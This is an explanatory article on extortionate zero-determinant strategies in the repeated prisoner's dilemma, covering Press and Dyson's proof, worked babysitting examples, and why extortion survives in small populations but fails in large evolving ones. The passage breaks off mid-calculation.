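# Extortion in repeated games and how it fares in evolving populations

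## What does extortion mean in a repeated game, and what does it mean for a strategy to evolve?

Extortion in a repeated game is a way of playing that makes full cooperation the other player's best reply while the extortioner keeps the larger share of the gains. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson introduced the idea in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). They proved that when the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, one of them can impose on any opponent an unequal split of whatever the pair gains.

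A strategy that wins every encounter can still die out in a population, because people (or animals, or firms) drop strategies that earn little and take up ones that earn more. Evolutionary game theory studies such populations, and most of the research on extortion since 2012 belongs to this field.

### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The four possible payoffs are conventionally labelled T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker's payoff).

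| What happens | Your payoff | Conventional values | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You defect, the other cooperates | T | 5 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | R | 3 | 2 |
| Both defect | P | 1 | 0 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | S | 0 | −1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, since T is greater than R and P is greater than S. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get P, although each would get the higher score R if both cooperated. The definition also requires 2R to exceed T + S, so that two players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

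The last column is the donation game, the simplest version. A player who cooperates gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c to themselves, and a player who defects does nothing. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) uses b = 3 and c = 1 in its simulations, which makes these values a convenient standard case.

Repetition changes the problem because today's move can affect how the other player treats you tomorrow. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives everyday examples: executives who trade favours, a journalist who writes kindly about a source in the hope of further leaks, and two dominant firms that both keep prices high. Cooperation between players can hurt other people, as the high prices hurt the firms' customers. If players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason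 to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Theorists therefore leave the end uncertain, or let the game run forever and compare average payoffs per round.

### Strategies that remember one round

A strategy could draw on the entire history of play. Much of the theory restricts itself to memory-one strategies, which look only at the previous round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome that the player may just have had. (It also needs an opening move, which theorists usually ignore because its effect fades in a long game.) Four of these strategies turn up constantly:

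| Strategy | after R | after S | after T | after P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round, so it repeats a move that earned a high payoff (R or T) and changes one that earned a low payoff (S or P).

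Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift differ in how they respond to a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating in the donation game and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperation, and from then on they alternate, earning 3 and −1 in turn. Each averages 1 a round instead of 2 until another accident breaks the pattern. If both players use win-stay, lose-shift instead, the victim switches to defection and the offender keeps defecting because it earned 3. After that one round of mutual defection, both switch back to cooperating.

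Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a memory-one opponent. Whatever strategy the long-memory player uses, some memory-one strategy would produce exactly the same scores against that opponent. The theorem covers only one pairing at a time, so it leaves open whether a long memory helps a player who faces many different opponents.

### Extortion without a threat

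Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Bea, each decide every week whether to babysit for the other. Whoever babysits loses 1 point and the other parent gains 3, so if both babysit every week, each nets 2 points a week. But Bea never babysits the week after Ann has refused, and the week after Ann has helped, she babysits at random, with probability 5/7.

Each time Ann sits, she gives up 1 and gets back, on average, five sevenths of 3, or about 2.14, so her best reply is to sit every week. She then nets about 1.14 a week and Bea about 2.29, exactly twice as much. The ratio stays at two to one if Ann sits less often. Written as a memory-one strategy, Bea's rule is (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0), and her extortion factor, χ, is 2.

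*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) describes extortioners in similar terms. An extortioner keeps a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, cooperates often enough that the opponent does best by cooperating fully, and still cooperates less often than the opponent does. Unlike extortion in the ordinary sense, this involves no open force or threats. No single move reveals it either, because the unfairness lies in the long-run pattern, so Bea looks like a slightly unreliable friend.

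The extortioner has to concede something. If Bea never sat, she would collect 3 for every evening Ann gave her, but Ann would have no reason to give any. Press and Dyson point out that the same limit applies to very large extortion factors, because the more the extortioner demands, the closer the opponent's best attainable payoff falls to P and the less incentive the opponent has to cooperate.

### How a strategy evolves

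A strategy evolves when its share of a population changes. This can happen without any player reasoning about the game, as long as players who earn more are copied more and new strategies occasionally appear at random.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund model the copying as imitation. Pick two players, A and B, at random and compare their average payoffs, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$. Then A takes over B's strategy with probability

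$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}$$

where s, the strength of selection, sets how much payoffs count. With s = 0, A tosses a coin. With s = 1, a B who earns one point more than A wins A over 73% of the time, and a B who earns one point less still manages it 27% of the time. Occasionally a player drops its strategy and picks another at random, which is what mutation means in these models.

The Moran process is the equivalent for reproduction. At each step one player reproduces, and each player's chance of being chosen is proportional to its fitness (a number that rises with its payoff). The offspring replaces a randomly chosen member, so the population stays the same size. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, ran a variant with 1,024 simulated players.

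Either way, luck plays a part, and the usual measure of a newcomer's prospects takes account of it. The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy which starts with a single player ends up with the entire population. For a newcomer who does exactly as well as everyone else in a population of N, it is 1/N. For one whose fitness is always r times that of the residents, the Moran process gives

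$$\frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^{N}}$$

A newcomer 10% less fit than the rest (r = 0.9) takes over a population of 10 about 6% of the time, not far below the 10% for a neutral newcomer. In a population of 100, its chance is about three in a million. A newcomer 10% fitter than the rest takes over a population of 100 about 9% of the time, which is nine times the neutral chance, but even this better strategy usually dies out while it is rare. Inferior strategies take over small populations far more often because they need only a few lucky steps.

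In a game, a player's payoff depends on whom it meets, which changes as the strategy spreads, so r has to be recalculated at every step. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The population then spends nearly all its time with everyone playing the same strategy, and fixation probabilities determine how it moves from one such state to another.

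The arithmetic doesn't depend on how a strategy passes from one player to the next, whether through genes, habit or commerce. Axelrod remarks that people often keep using strategies that work and drop those that fail, and that a member of Congress who gets nowhere with colleagues will not be a member for long. In commerce, firms copy a more profitable rival's pricing rule or go out of business. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Game Theory* suggests that similar pressures may act on AI developers and on AI systems themselves. The speed and accuracy of copying do differ between these cases, so a result about "evolution" in one may not hold unchanged in another.

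### Axelrod's tournaments and the surprise of 2012

Most people who knew the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012 knew it through two computer tournaments. Axelrod (1980) reported the first in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Fourteen programs, mainly from experts in game theory, played each other and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. Axelrod then circulated the results, invited new programs, and received more than sixty, many from computer hobbyists. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again. Axelrod thought it won because it never defects first, retaliates when provoked, forgives, doesn't try to outdo its opponent, and is easy to understand.

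That lesson has held up only in part. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs to run on modern machines and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so chance could have made it the winner of the original tournament. The programs in that tournament cooperated about 75% of the time, which helped tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, Borufsen's program finished tenth and tit-for-tat finished lower. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

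Still, the popular lesson was that nice, fair strategies win, and the 2012 paper seemed to contradict it. In a discussion on the website Edge, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), the science writer William Poundstone wrote that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". *Game theory explains how cooperation evolved* (2015), a journalist's account, likewise presents the result as undermining the optimistic view that self-interest could sustain a cooperative community.

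As *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out, the folk theorem, a standard result of game theory, had long shown that a sufficiently long repeated game has many equilibria, and that in most of them one player earns more than the other. But each equilibrium requires both players to use particular strategies, whereas Press and Dyson found strategies that guarantee their user at least as much as the opponent gets, whatever the opponent does.

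The word "evolutionary" in Press and Dyson's title caused much of the confusion. They used "evolutionary player" to mean, roughly, someone who keeps adjusting their own strategy to raise their own score without considering what the other player is trying to do. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two founders of the evolutionary theory of these games, objected in the Edge discussion that such a player adapts but does not evolve. Evolution needs a population. Success there, unlike in a two-player contest, makes a strategy more common, so its users meet each other more often, and two extortioners who each insist on twice the other's gain both end up with nothing.

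Winning matches and spreading through a population are different things, and a strategy can do well at one and badly at the other. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a long post against the hype about these strategies, the mathematician Mike Shulman (2012) observes that tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match. It does well because it has many high-scoring games. He also reports a tournament of about twenty strategies that the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran. An extortioner with χ = 2 won more matches than any other strategy except always-defect, but it finished second to last on points, with always-defect last.

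Dyson drew the opposite conclusion from the same tournament. The strategy with the best scores won few matches, so he judged it the worst for evolution and declared that defection wins. His conclusion would follow if players copied whoever had beaten the most opponents. Under imitation and in the Moran process, however, they copy whoever has the most points, and on that assumption Shulman's argument is stronger.

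A strategy can win its matches against another and still earn less on average, as an example without extortioners shows. In the donation game, always-defect beats win-stay, lose-shift by 1.5 to −0.5 a round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 each, while two defectors earn 0. In a large population where seven in ten play win-stay, lose-shift, those players average 1.25 and the defectors 1.05, although the defectors win every match between the two. If fewer than half play win-stay, lose-shift, the defectors earn more. As Adami and Hintze write, "winning isn't everything". A strategy must also play well against itself.

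Much larger simulations support this. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, computed fixation probabilities in the Moran process for every pairing of 164 strategies. Players with long memories and complex behaviour did better there than many strategies that do well in two-player contests. The two questions become the same only in a population of two, where players never meet a copy of themselves unless one strategy has already taken over. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund note that Press and Dyson had analysed this limiting case.

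## How can one player force an unequal split on any opponent?

Bea's babysitting rule depends only on the previous week, yet Ann can't change the two-to-one ratio of their gains, however she plays and however much of the past she remembers. Press and Dyson proved this kind of result with determinants. Hilbe and colleagues give a shorter proof that uses little more than addition.

### Counting changes of mind

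After Bea switches from cooperating to defecting, she must switch back before she can make that switch again. Over a whole game, the numbers of switches in the two directions therefore differ by at most one. This is true of any player with any strategy.

To put this in terms of probabilities, let $(p_R, p_S, p_T, p_P)$ be Bea's chances of cooperating after each outcome, and let $s_R(n), s_S(n), s_T(n), s_P(n)$ be the chances that round n ends in each outcome, seen from her side. Her chance of cooperating in round n is

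$$x(n) = s_R(n) + s_S(n)$$

because R and S are the outcomes in which she cooperated. Her chance of cooperating in the next round is

$$x(n+1) = p_R\,s_R(n) + p_S\,s_S(n) + p_T\,s_T(n) + p_P\,s_P(n)$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the change:

$$x(n+1)-x(n) = (p_R-1)\,s_R(n) + (p_S-1)\,s_S(n) + p_T\,s_T(n) + p_P\,s_P(n)$$

Now add up these changes over N rounds. Everything in between cancels, which leaves x(N) − x(0). That number lies between −1 and 1, so after division by N it shrinks to zero as the game goes on. If $v_R, v_S, v_T, v_P$ are the long-run shares of rounds that end in each outcome, then

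$$(p_R-1)\,v_R + (p_S-1)\,v_S + p_T\,v_T + p_P\,v_P = 0$$

Ann's behaviour influences the four shares, but the argument doesn't depend on how she picks her moves. The equation therefore holds even if she remembers a thousand rounds or changes strategy every week.

### From an identity to a split

The four coefficients in that equation are Bea's to choose. Her trick is to choose them in proportion to a combination of the two players' payoffs. Here are the coefficients for her rule, (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0), in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1:

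| Outcome for Bea | Coefficient | Bea's payoff | Ann's payoff | Bea's minus twice Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 5/7 − 1 = −2/7 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| S | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 | 3 | −7 |
| T | 5/7 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every coefficient is one seventh of the number in the last column, so the identity implies that Bea's payoff minus twice Ann's averages zero in the long run. Bea therefore gets exactly twice what Ann gets on average. After N rounds, the expected gap between Bea's average payoff and twice Ann's is at most 7/N, so after a hundred rounds it is at most 0.07 points a round.

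In general, write $\pi_B$ and $\pi_A$ for Bea's and Ann's long-run payoffs, and suppose that Bea can find numbers α, β and γ for which

$$\begin{aligned}
p_R - 1 &= \alpha R + \beta R + \gamma\\
p_S - 1 &= \alpha S + \beta T + \gamma\\
p_T &= \alpha T + \beta S + \gamma\\
p_P &= \alpha P + \beta P + \gamma
\end{aligned}$$

Then the same substitution gives

$$\alpha\,\pi_B + \beta\,\pi_A + \gamma = 0$$

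against every opponent. A memory-one strategy that satisfies these equations is a zero-determinant strategy. The catch is that all four p's must be probabilities, between 0 and 1, and this rules out many relations that look fine on paper.

The name "zero-determinant" comes from the original proof. When two memory-one players meet, each outcome determines the chances of the next, and Press and Dyson wrote any weighted sum of the resulting long-run payoffs as a ratio of two 4 × 4 determinants. In the numerator's determinant, one column depends only on Bea's strategy, and another lists the chosen combination of payoffs. If Bea makes those two columns proportional, the determinant is zero, and so is the weighted sum. Hilbe and colleagues adapted the elementary argument from an earlier article, *Equal pay for all prisoners* by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), so the power to fix an opponent's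 payoff was already known when Press and Dyson found the larger family.

Bea can shrink every coefficient in the table by the same factor and still enforce the two-to-one ratio. If she halves them, her rule becomes (6/7, 1/2, 5/14, 0), and she switches moves less often. She can't shrink them all the way to zero, because she would then repeat her first move forever and enforce no ratio.

### What a player can enforce

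In the donation game, a memory-one strategy is zero-determinant exactly when $p_R + p_P = p_S + p_T$. Tit-for-tat meets this condition, but win-stay, lose-shift does not. Always-cooperate also meets it. With b = 3 and c = 1, it guarantees that the player's own payoff plus three times the opponent's equals 8. Against a constant defector, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. Enforcing a linear relation between the payoffs therefore doesn't by itself give a player an advantage, because that depends on which relation the player enforces.

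**Equalizers** fix the opponent's payoff (α = 0). Suppose Bea cooperates with probability 2/3 after Ann cooperates and 1/3 after Ann defects. When Ann cooperates, she loses 1 point but raises her chance of receiving 3 points next week from 1/3 to 2/3, an expected gain of 1 point. She therefore averages 1 point a week whatever she does. Bea can use similar rules to fix Ann's payoff at any level between P and R, but she can't fix her own, which in this example ranges from −1/3 if Ann always defects to 7/3 if Ann always cooperates. Press and Dyson showed that the only candidate for fixing one's own payoff is the useless rule of always repeating one's first move.

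An equalizer gives the opponent no reason to do anything in particular. Press and Dyson suggest getting around this by slowly moving the fixed score up and down as a reward. Bea could reward any arbitrary feature of Ann's last thousand moves, and Ann, looking only at her own score, would learn to produce it.

**Extortioners** claim χ times the opponent's surplus:

$$\pi_B - P = \chi\,(\pi_A - P), \qquad \chi > 1$$

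Extortionate strategies never cooperate after mutual defection. In the donation game, the simplest ones, such as Bea's, never cooperate after the opponent defects, and cooperate with probability (b + χc)/(c + χb) after the opponent cooperates. The table shows how this probability and the payoffs against an opponent who always cooperates change with χ, again with b = 3 and c = 1.

| χ | Chance of returning cooperation | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Total |
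|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5/7 | 16/7 ≈ 2.29 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.58 | 0.26 | 2.84 |
| limit as χ grows | 1/3 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |

If Bea raises χ from 2 to 10, she gains about 0.3 points a week and Ann loses about 0.9. Extortion lowers their combined score because the extortioner gains by withholding help that would have given the other player three times as many points as the extortioner gave up.

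With the conventional payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0), a player's surplus is what it earns above 1. One of Press and Dyson's example rules, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), enforces χ = 3. Against an opponent who always cooperates, it earns about 3.73 and the opponent earns about 1.91, so the surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91.

**Generous strategies** measure from R, the payoff of full cooperation, instead of from P:

$$\pi_B - R = \chi\,(\pi_A - R), \qquad \chi > 1$$

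If play falls short of full cooperation, the generous player loses χ times as much as the opponent does. Bea's generous counterpart is (1, 2/7, 1, 2/7). Against an opponent who always defects, she averages −2/7 and the opponent averages 6/7. Full cooperation would have given each of them 2, so she falls short by 16/7 and the opponent by 8/7. Despite these larger losses, generous strategies do far better than extortionate ones in large populations, as a later section explains.

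### Why the opponent does best by cooperating

Suppose that in the long run Bea cooperates in a share x of the weeks and Ann in a share y. Then Bea averages 3y − x and Ann averages 3x − y. Since Bea's payoff must be twice Ann's,

$$3y - x = 2(3x - y), \quad\text{so}\quad x = \tfrac{5}{7}\,y$$

and Ann's payoff is 3x − y = (8/7)y. Her payoff is proportional to how often she cooperates, and nothing else about her play matters, neither timing nor pattern nor cunning. She does best with y = 1, which gives her 8/7 and Bea 16/7. If she always defects, Bea soon stops cooperating and both get 0.

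This argument covers every χ = 2 extortioner in this game, including the slower (6/7, 1/2, 5/14, 0). It also explains some otherwise strange results. Tit-for-tat earns nothing against Bea because it retaliates each time she fails to return a favour, and the two eventually get stuck in mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift does a little better. In the long run it cooperates in 7 weeks out of 19, so it earns 8/19 (about 0.42) and Bea earns 16/19 (about 0.84).

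An opponent who knows none of this may still find the way to full cooperation by trial and error. Suppose Ann simply adjusts her four probabilities in directions that raise her payoff. She might get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes her worse off although a much better strategy exists further away. Press and Dyson tested this numerically with χ = 5 and the conventional payoffs. The adapting player began by always defecting and took small steps that raised its payoff, and the ten runs differed in how easily each of the four probabilities could move. All ten ended at the highest scores the extortioner's rule allows, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the adapter. Press and Dyson thought it likely that a path to the highest scores exists in every case, but had no proof.

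Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, proved the stronger result that every such path leads to Ann's maximum payoff, provided that S + T lies between 2P and 2R, which holds for both sets of payoffs used here. They examined how Ann's payoff changes when she raises one of her four probabilities. The formula for this change splits into factors that are linear in each of her other three probabilities. Each factor takes its extreme values when those three probabilities are all 0 or 1, so it is enough to check eight cases. None of the values is negative, and until Ann reaches her maximum, she can always gain by raising at least one of the four probabilities.

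Against Bea, she ends up cooperating after any round in which she cooperated herself. Once she starts, she never stops, so how she would respond to her own defection doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Her final strategy may therefore differ from always-cooperate, but Chen and Zinger treat it as full cooperation in practice.

The same theorem covers tit-for-tat and generous strategies, so a player who wants mutual cooperation from a selfish adapter can get it without extortion. But the theorem assumes a rather idealized adapter, who improves smoothly, never accepts a lower payoff, and doesn't stall along the way. It doesn't cover someone who estimates payoffs from a few rounds that may have been lucky or unlucky. It also requires the extortioner's linear relation. Against strategies without that relation, Chen and Zinger found cases where slightly more cooperation from one player makes both players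 worse off.

### When the opponent can refuse

So far Ann has treated Bea's rule as a fixed part of her environment. Press and Dyson contrast this kind of player with one who has a "theory of mind", meaning only that the player believes the extortioner has a strategy and might change it in response to what the player does.

For Ann, that belief turns the game into something close to an ultimatum game. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can either accept the proposal or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Bea's χ is the proposal, and Ann refuses by defecting. When Ann refuses, she loses 8/7 a week and Bea loses 16/7, but Ann hopes that Bea will then settle for a smaller χ.

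Refusing makes sense for Ann only if Bea is paying attention. Press and Dyson imagine an extortioner who sets her strategy and then stops watching the game. Refusing her achieves nothing, and even an opponent who fully understands the situation can do no better than cooperate. Ann's understanding protects her only if Bea can notice the refusal and is willing to give way. An extortioner who can credibly commit herself is therefore in a stronger position than one who stays flexible. Press and Dyson advise the extortioner to leave the fixed rule running against an opponent who only adapts. Against an opponent who thinks about her, they advise her to watch for refusals and consider lowering χ, perhaps all the way to 1.

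If both players know about zero-determinant strategies, they could also agree that each will use an equalizer to set the other's payoff at R. Neither could then gain by defecting, since neither would control their own score, and each could punish the other for breaking the agreement.

This account of what a thoughtful opponent would do is an interpretation, not a theorem like the two-to-one split. It doesn't establish how often real opponents refuse, but the experiments on people, discussed later, provide evidence on that.

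### What "dominate" means

Press and Dyson use "dominate" in their title to mean that the extortioner does at least as well as the opponent, as Hilbe and colleagues point out. Readers may misread the word because in ordinary game theory, strategy A dominates strategy B if a player who uses A does at least as well as one who uses B, whatever the other player does.

Suppose you and your opponent can each play either Bea's rule or win-stay, lose-shift. If your opponent plays win-stay, lose-shift, you earn 2 by doing the same and only 0.84 with Bea's rule. If your opponent plays Bea's rule, you earn 0.42 with win-stay, lose-shift and 0 with Bea's rule. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore earns you more whichever rule your opponent plays, even though Bea's rule outscores it when the two meet.

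Once Bea's rule has led Ann to cooperate every week regardless of what Bea does, Bea would earn more by never cooperating than by keeping to the rule. But she has to keep to it for as long as Ann might notice a change and adjust.

To extort someone at a chosen rate, you also have to know their payoffs. Bea's 5/7 depends on what an evening's babysitting is worth to Ann. If it were worth 1.2 points instead of 3, Ann would get back only about 0.86 for each point she gave up and would do best to stop.

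### Shorter games, longer memories and mistakes

The derivation was for an endless game. Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability δ, so that it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The same mathematics describes players who care less about later rounds. The first move now matters, and Bea has to open with a defection. She also has to return cooperation more often, with probability 5/(7δ), because Ann only gets her favour back if there is another round. The chance of another round times the chance that Bea then returns the favour is 5/7, as before, and the expected split is again exactly two to one.

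Since 5/(7δ) can't be more than 1, this works only if δ is at least 5/7, which means the game lasts at least 3.5 rounds on average. When δ is exactly 5/7, Bea defects once and then plays plain tit-for-tat. She never needs to withhold another favour at random, because the chance that the game ends before she has to repay has the same effect.

*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) gives a formula for the shortest game in which a player can enforce a given relation, whatever strategy they use. For this example, the minimum δ is 5/7, so no other strategy could work in a shorter game. Greedier demands can be enforced in shorter games, and χ = 10 requires a δ of only about 0.42. But no strategy can enforce an exactly equal split in a finite prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat guarantees equal payoffs only in an endless game, because in a finite one an opponent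 who defects first may never face retaliation.

Equalizers also exist in shorter games. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found that equalizers in the donation game need a δ of at least c/b, which is 1/3 here. They also showed that the only memory-one strategies that enforce a linear relation in these games are zero-determinant strategies and unconditional ones, in which a player cooperates with the same probability in every round.

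The guarantee in a finite game applies to expected payoffs, and a single game can turn out very differently. At δ = 5/7, two games in seven end after the first round. If Ann cooperated in that round, she has lost 1 and Bea has gained 3, with no later week to offset the difference.

A longer memory doesn't let Bea enforce any more relations. The earlier theorem about memory left this question open because it concerned an opponent with a longer memory. Dimou and McAvoy showed that any relation a player can enforce with unlimited memory, the player can also enforce by looking back a single round. The player has to recall the opponent's last move and the probabilities the player used to choose their own, rather than the move that chance then picked. In the donation game, the opponent's last move is enough. A computer can check whether a given relation is enforceable, and find a strategy that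 enforces it, in a reasonable amount of time.

Dimou and McAvoy's method also lets a player keep the payoffs on one side of a line instead of exactly on it, so that the opponent gets at least or at most a certain share. In an example with the conventional payoffs and δ = 0.95, they loosen a generous strategy in this way, and a selfish opponent still does best by choosing mutual cooperation. A player can therefore shape an opponent's incentives without enforcing an exact split. Dimou and McAvoy add that a group of players can use the same strategies on outsiders if its members coordinate their moves. Researchers have also begun to study such control in games whose conditions change from round to round.

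Mistakes are less well understood. If Ann makes a move she didn't intend, the split still holds, because it holds for anything she does, but it changes if Bea misreads Ann's moves. Suppose Bea mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, one time in twenty. When Ann always cooperates, Bea now averages 2.32 and Ann 1.04, a ratio of about 2.2. When Ann always defects, Bea occasionally cooperates by mistake and averages −0.04 to Ann's 0.11. Ann still does much better by cooperating, so she still has an incentive to do so, but Bea is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as Ann. Dimou and McAvoy expect enforcement to become subtler when players can't observe each other perfectly, and they list robustness to noise as an open question.

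## Why does extortion survive in small populations and fail in large ones?

Suppose Bea's neighbours notice how well she does from babysitting and copy her rule. When two of the copiers meet, every favour has a 2/7 chance of going unreturned, and neither player restarts a chain of favours once it breaks, so in the long run they earn nothing from each other. Even if both sit in the first week, each has less than a 4% chance of sitting ten weeks later.

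An extortioner's payoff comes entirely from players who use other strategies, so it shrinks whenever one of them copies the extortioner. This happens in populations of every size, but in a very small one the extortioner's lead over its victims can make up for the loss.

### Extortioners depend on those who give in

Hilbe and colleagues calculated what an extortioner and four familiar strategies earn against one another. The table gives their results for b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2. Each number is the average payoff per round that the strategy on the left earns against the one at the top.

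| | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Extortioner | Always-cooperate | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Extortioner | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 2 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 2 | −1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The figures include the effect of rare mistakes, so two tit-for-tat players average 1 instead of 2. Mistakes also explain why win-stay, lose-shift earns 2.5 against always-cooperate. An accidental defection earns it 3, so it keeps defecting until its next mistake.

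An extortioner never loses a match. But it earns 0 against another extortioner, and none of the other four strategies earns less than 0 against an extortioner.

In a large population with only two strategies, these payoffs determine the outcome of most contests. Extortioners and always-defect both earn 0 whichever of the two they meet, so neither has an advantage. Tit-for-tat also earns 0 from extortioners, but it earns 1 from its own kind, so it earns more than extortion once a few players use it. As the previous section showed, win-stay, lose-shift does better than extortion against either opponent.

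Only always-cooperate gives extortioners a lasting place. Let x be the share of extortioners in a large population where everyone else always cooperates. An extortioner averages

$$\tfrac{16}{7}(1-x)$$

and a cooperator averages

$$\tfrac{8}{7}x + 2(1-x)$$

The two are equal when 1 − x = 4x, so the population settles at one extortioner to four cooperators. If extortioners become more common, they meet each other too often and earn less than cooperators. If they become rarer, they earn more. At the balance point everyone averages 1.83, although extortioners win every match against cooperators.

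In general, the ratio of extortioners to cooperators is c(χ − 1) to b + c. Greedier extortioners, those with a higher χ, therefore make up a larger share of the population, and the average payoff is lower. With χ = 5, half the population are extortioners and the average payoff is 1.25. With χ = 10, 69% are extortioners and the average is 0.79, compared with 2 under full cooperation. Extortioners can persist in these numbers because cooperating is the best available reply to them, and all of their income comes from cooperators.

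Such a mixture doesn't last once other strategies can appear. A player who switches to always-defect takes 3 from every cooperator and averages 2.40 in the one-to-four mixture, well above the residents' 1.83. A player who switches to win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.08. Neither succeeds by standing up to the extortioners, from whom they get less than the cooperators do. They succeed by exploiting the cooperators more than the extortioners do. (A greedier extortioner could also invade, for the same reason.)

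Hilbe and colleagues write that tit-for-tat can also invade this mixture, but their own payoffs show that it can't. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate both earn 2 from each cooperator, but always-cooperate also earns 1.14 from each extortioner, while tit-for-tat earns 0. Tit-for-tat therefore averages only 1.60 in the mixture and dies out. It can invade later if defectors have driven out the cooperators. The remaining extortioners and defectors all earn 0, while a few tit-for-tat players can earn more by cooperating with each other.

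Extortioners are also absent from every Nash equilibrium of the five-strategy game, meaning any mixture of strategies in which nobody could earn more by switching. If b is more than twice c, a population in which everyone plays win-stay, lose-shift is one such equilibrium. If b is less than twice c, it isn't, because a defector then earns more from win-stay, lose-shift players than they earn from each other.

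### How small is small enough?

So far we have assumed a population so large that everyone faces the same mix of opponents. In a small population the mix differs between players, because nobody plays against themselves. If three of five neighbours are extortioners, each extortioner has two extortioners among its four opponents, while each of the other neighbours has three.

Imagine a population of N extortioners in which one player switches to win-stay, lose-shift. Call its payoff against an extortioner a, so that the extortioner gets χa. The newcomer earns a from each of its N − 1 opponents and therefore averages a. Each extortioner earns χa from the newcomer and nothing from the other N − 2 players, so it averages χa/(N − 1). The newcomer is ahead if

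$$a > \frac{\chi a}{N-1}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad N > 1+\chi$$

With Bea's χ of 2, four players are enough for the newcomer to earn more than the extortioners. The value of a cancels out, so the same threshold applies to any lone newcomer who earns something from extortioners, including one who always cooperates. The lead of win-stay, lose-shift grows as it spreads, because its users earn 2 from each other. Above the threshold, it therefore stays ahead throughout the takeover.

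Luck still affects the outcome at these population sizes. The next table shows how often a single newcomer takes over the whole population under the imitation rule described earlier, with s = 1 and the same payoffs.

| Population size | Win-stay, lose-shift among extortioners | Extortioner among win-stay, lose-shift | Neutral newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 26% | 33% |
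| 5 | 36% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 36% | 0.1% | 10% |

The extortioner has the better prospects only in a population of two. With ten players, one extortioner in a thousand succeeds.

A greedier extortioner holds out longer. Hilbe and colleagues give an example with χ = 100. Win-stay, lose-shift then earns 0.01 from an extortioner, who earns 1.13 in return. Two win-stay, lose-shift players still earn 2 each, and two extortioners still earn 0. In an infinite population where 40% play win-stay, lose-shift, the averages are

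$$\begin{aligned}
\text{win-stay, lose-shift:}\quad & 2.00\times 0.4 + 0.01\times 0.6 = 0.81\\
\text{extortioner:}\quad & 1.13\times 0.4 + 0\times 0.6 = 0.45
\end{aligned}$$

Now take a population of five with the same proportions, two players using win-stay, lose-shift and three extortioners:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{win-stay, lose-shift:}\quad & 2.00\times \tfrac14 + 0.01\times \tfrac34 = 0.51\\
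\text{extortioner:}\quad & 1.13\times \tfrac24 + 0\times \tfrac24 = 0.57
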